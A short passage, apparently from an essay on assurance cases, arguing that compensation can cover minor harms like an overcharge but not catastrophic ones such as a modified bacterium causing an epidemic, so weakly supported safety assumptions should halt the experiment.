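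Compensation works well for an overcharge of 50 euros, but not for every kind of harm. In an assurance case for the modified bacterium, somebody would have to take responsibility for the assumption that it can't cause an epidemic. The laboratory could do so, but it couldn't compensate everyone if the assumption was wrong, and most of the people at risk would never have agreed to the experiment. If the evidence for the assumption is weak, the laboratory shouldn't go ahead, however good its proofs about the tank are.
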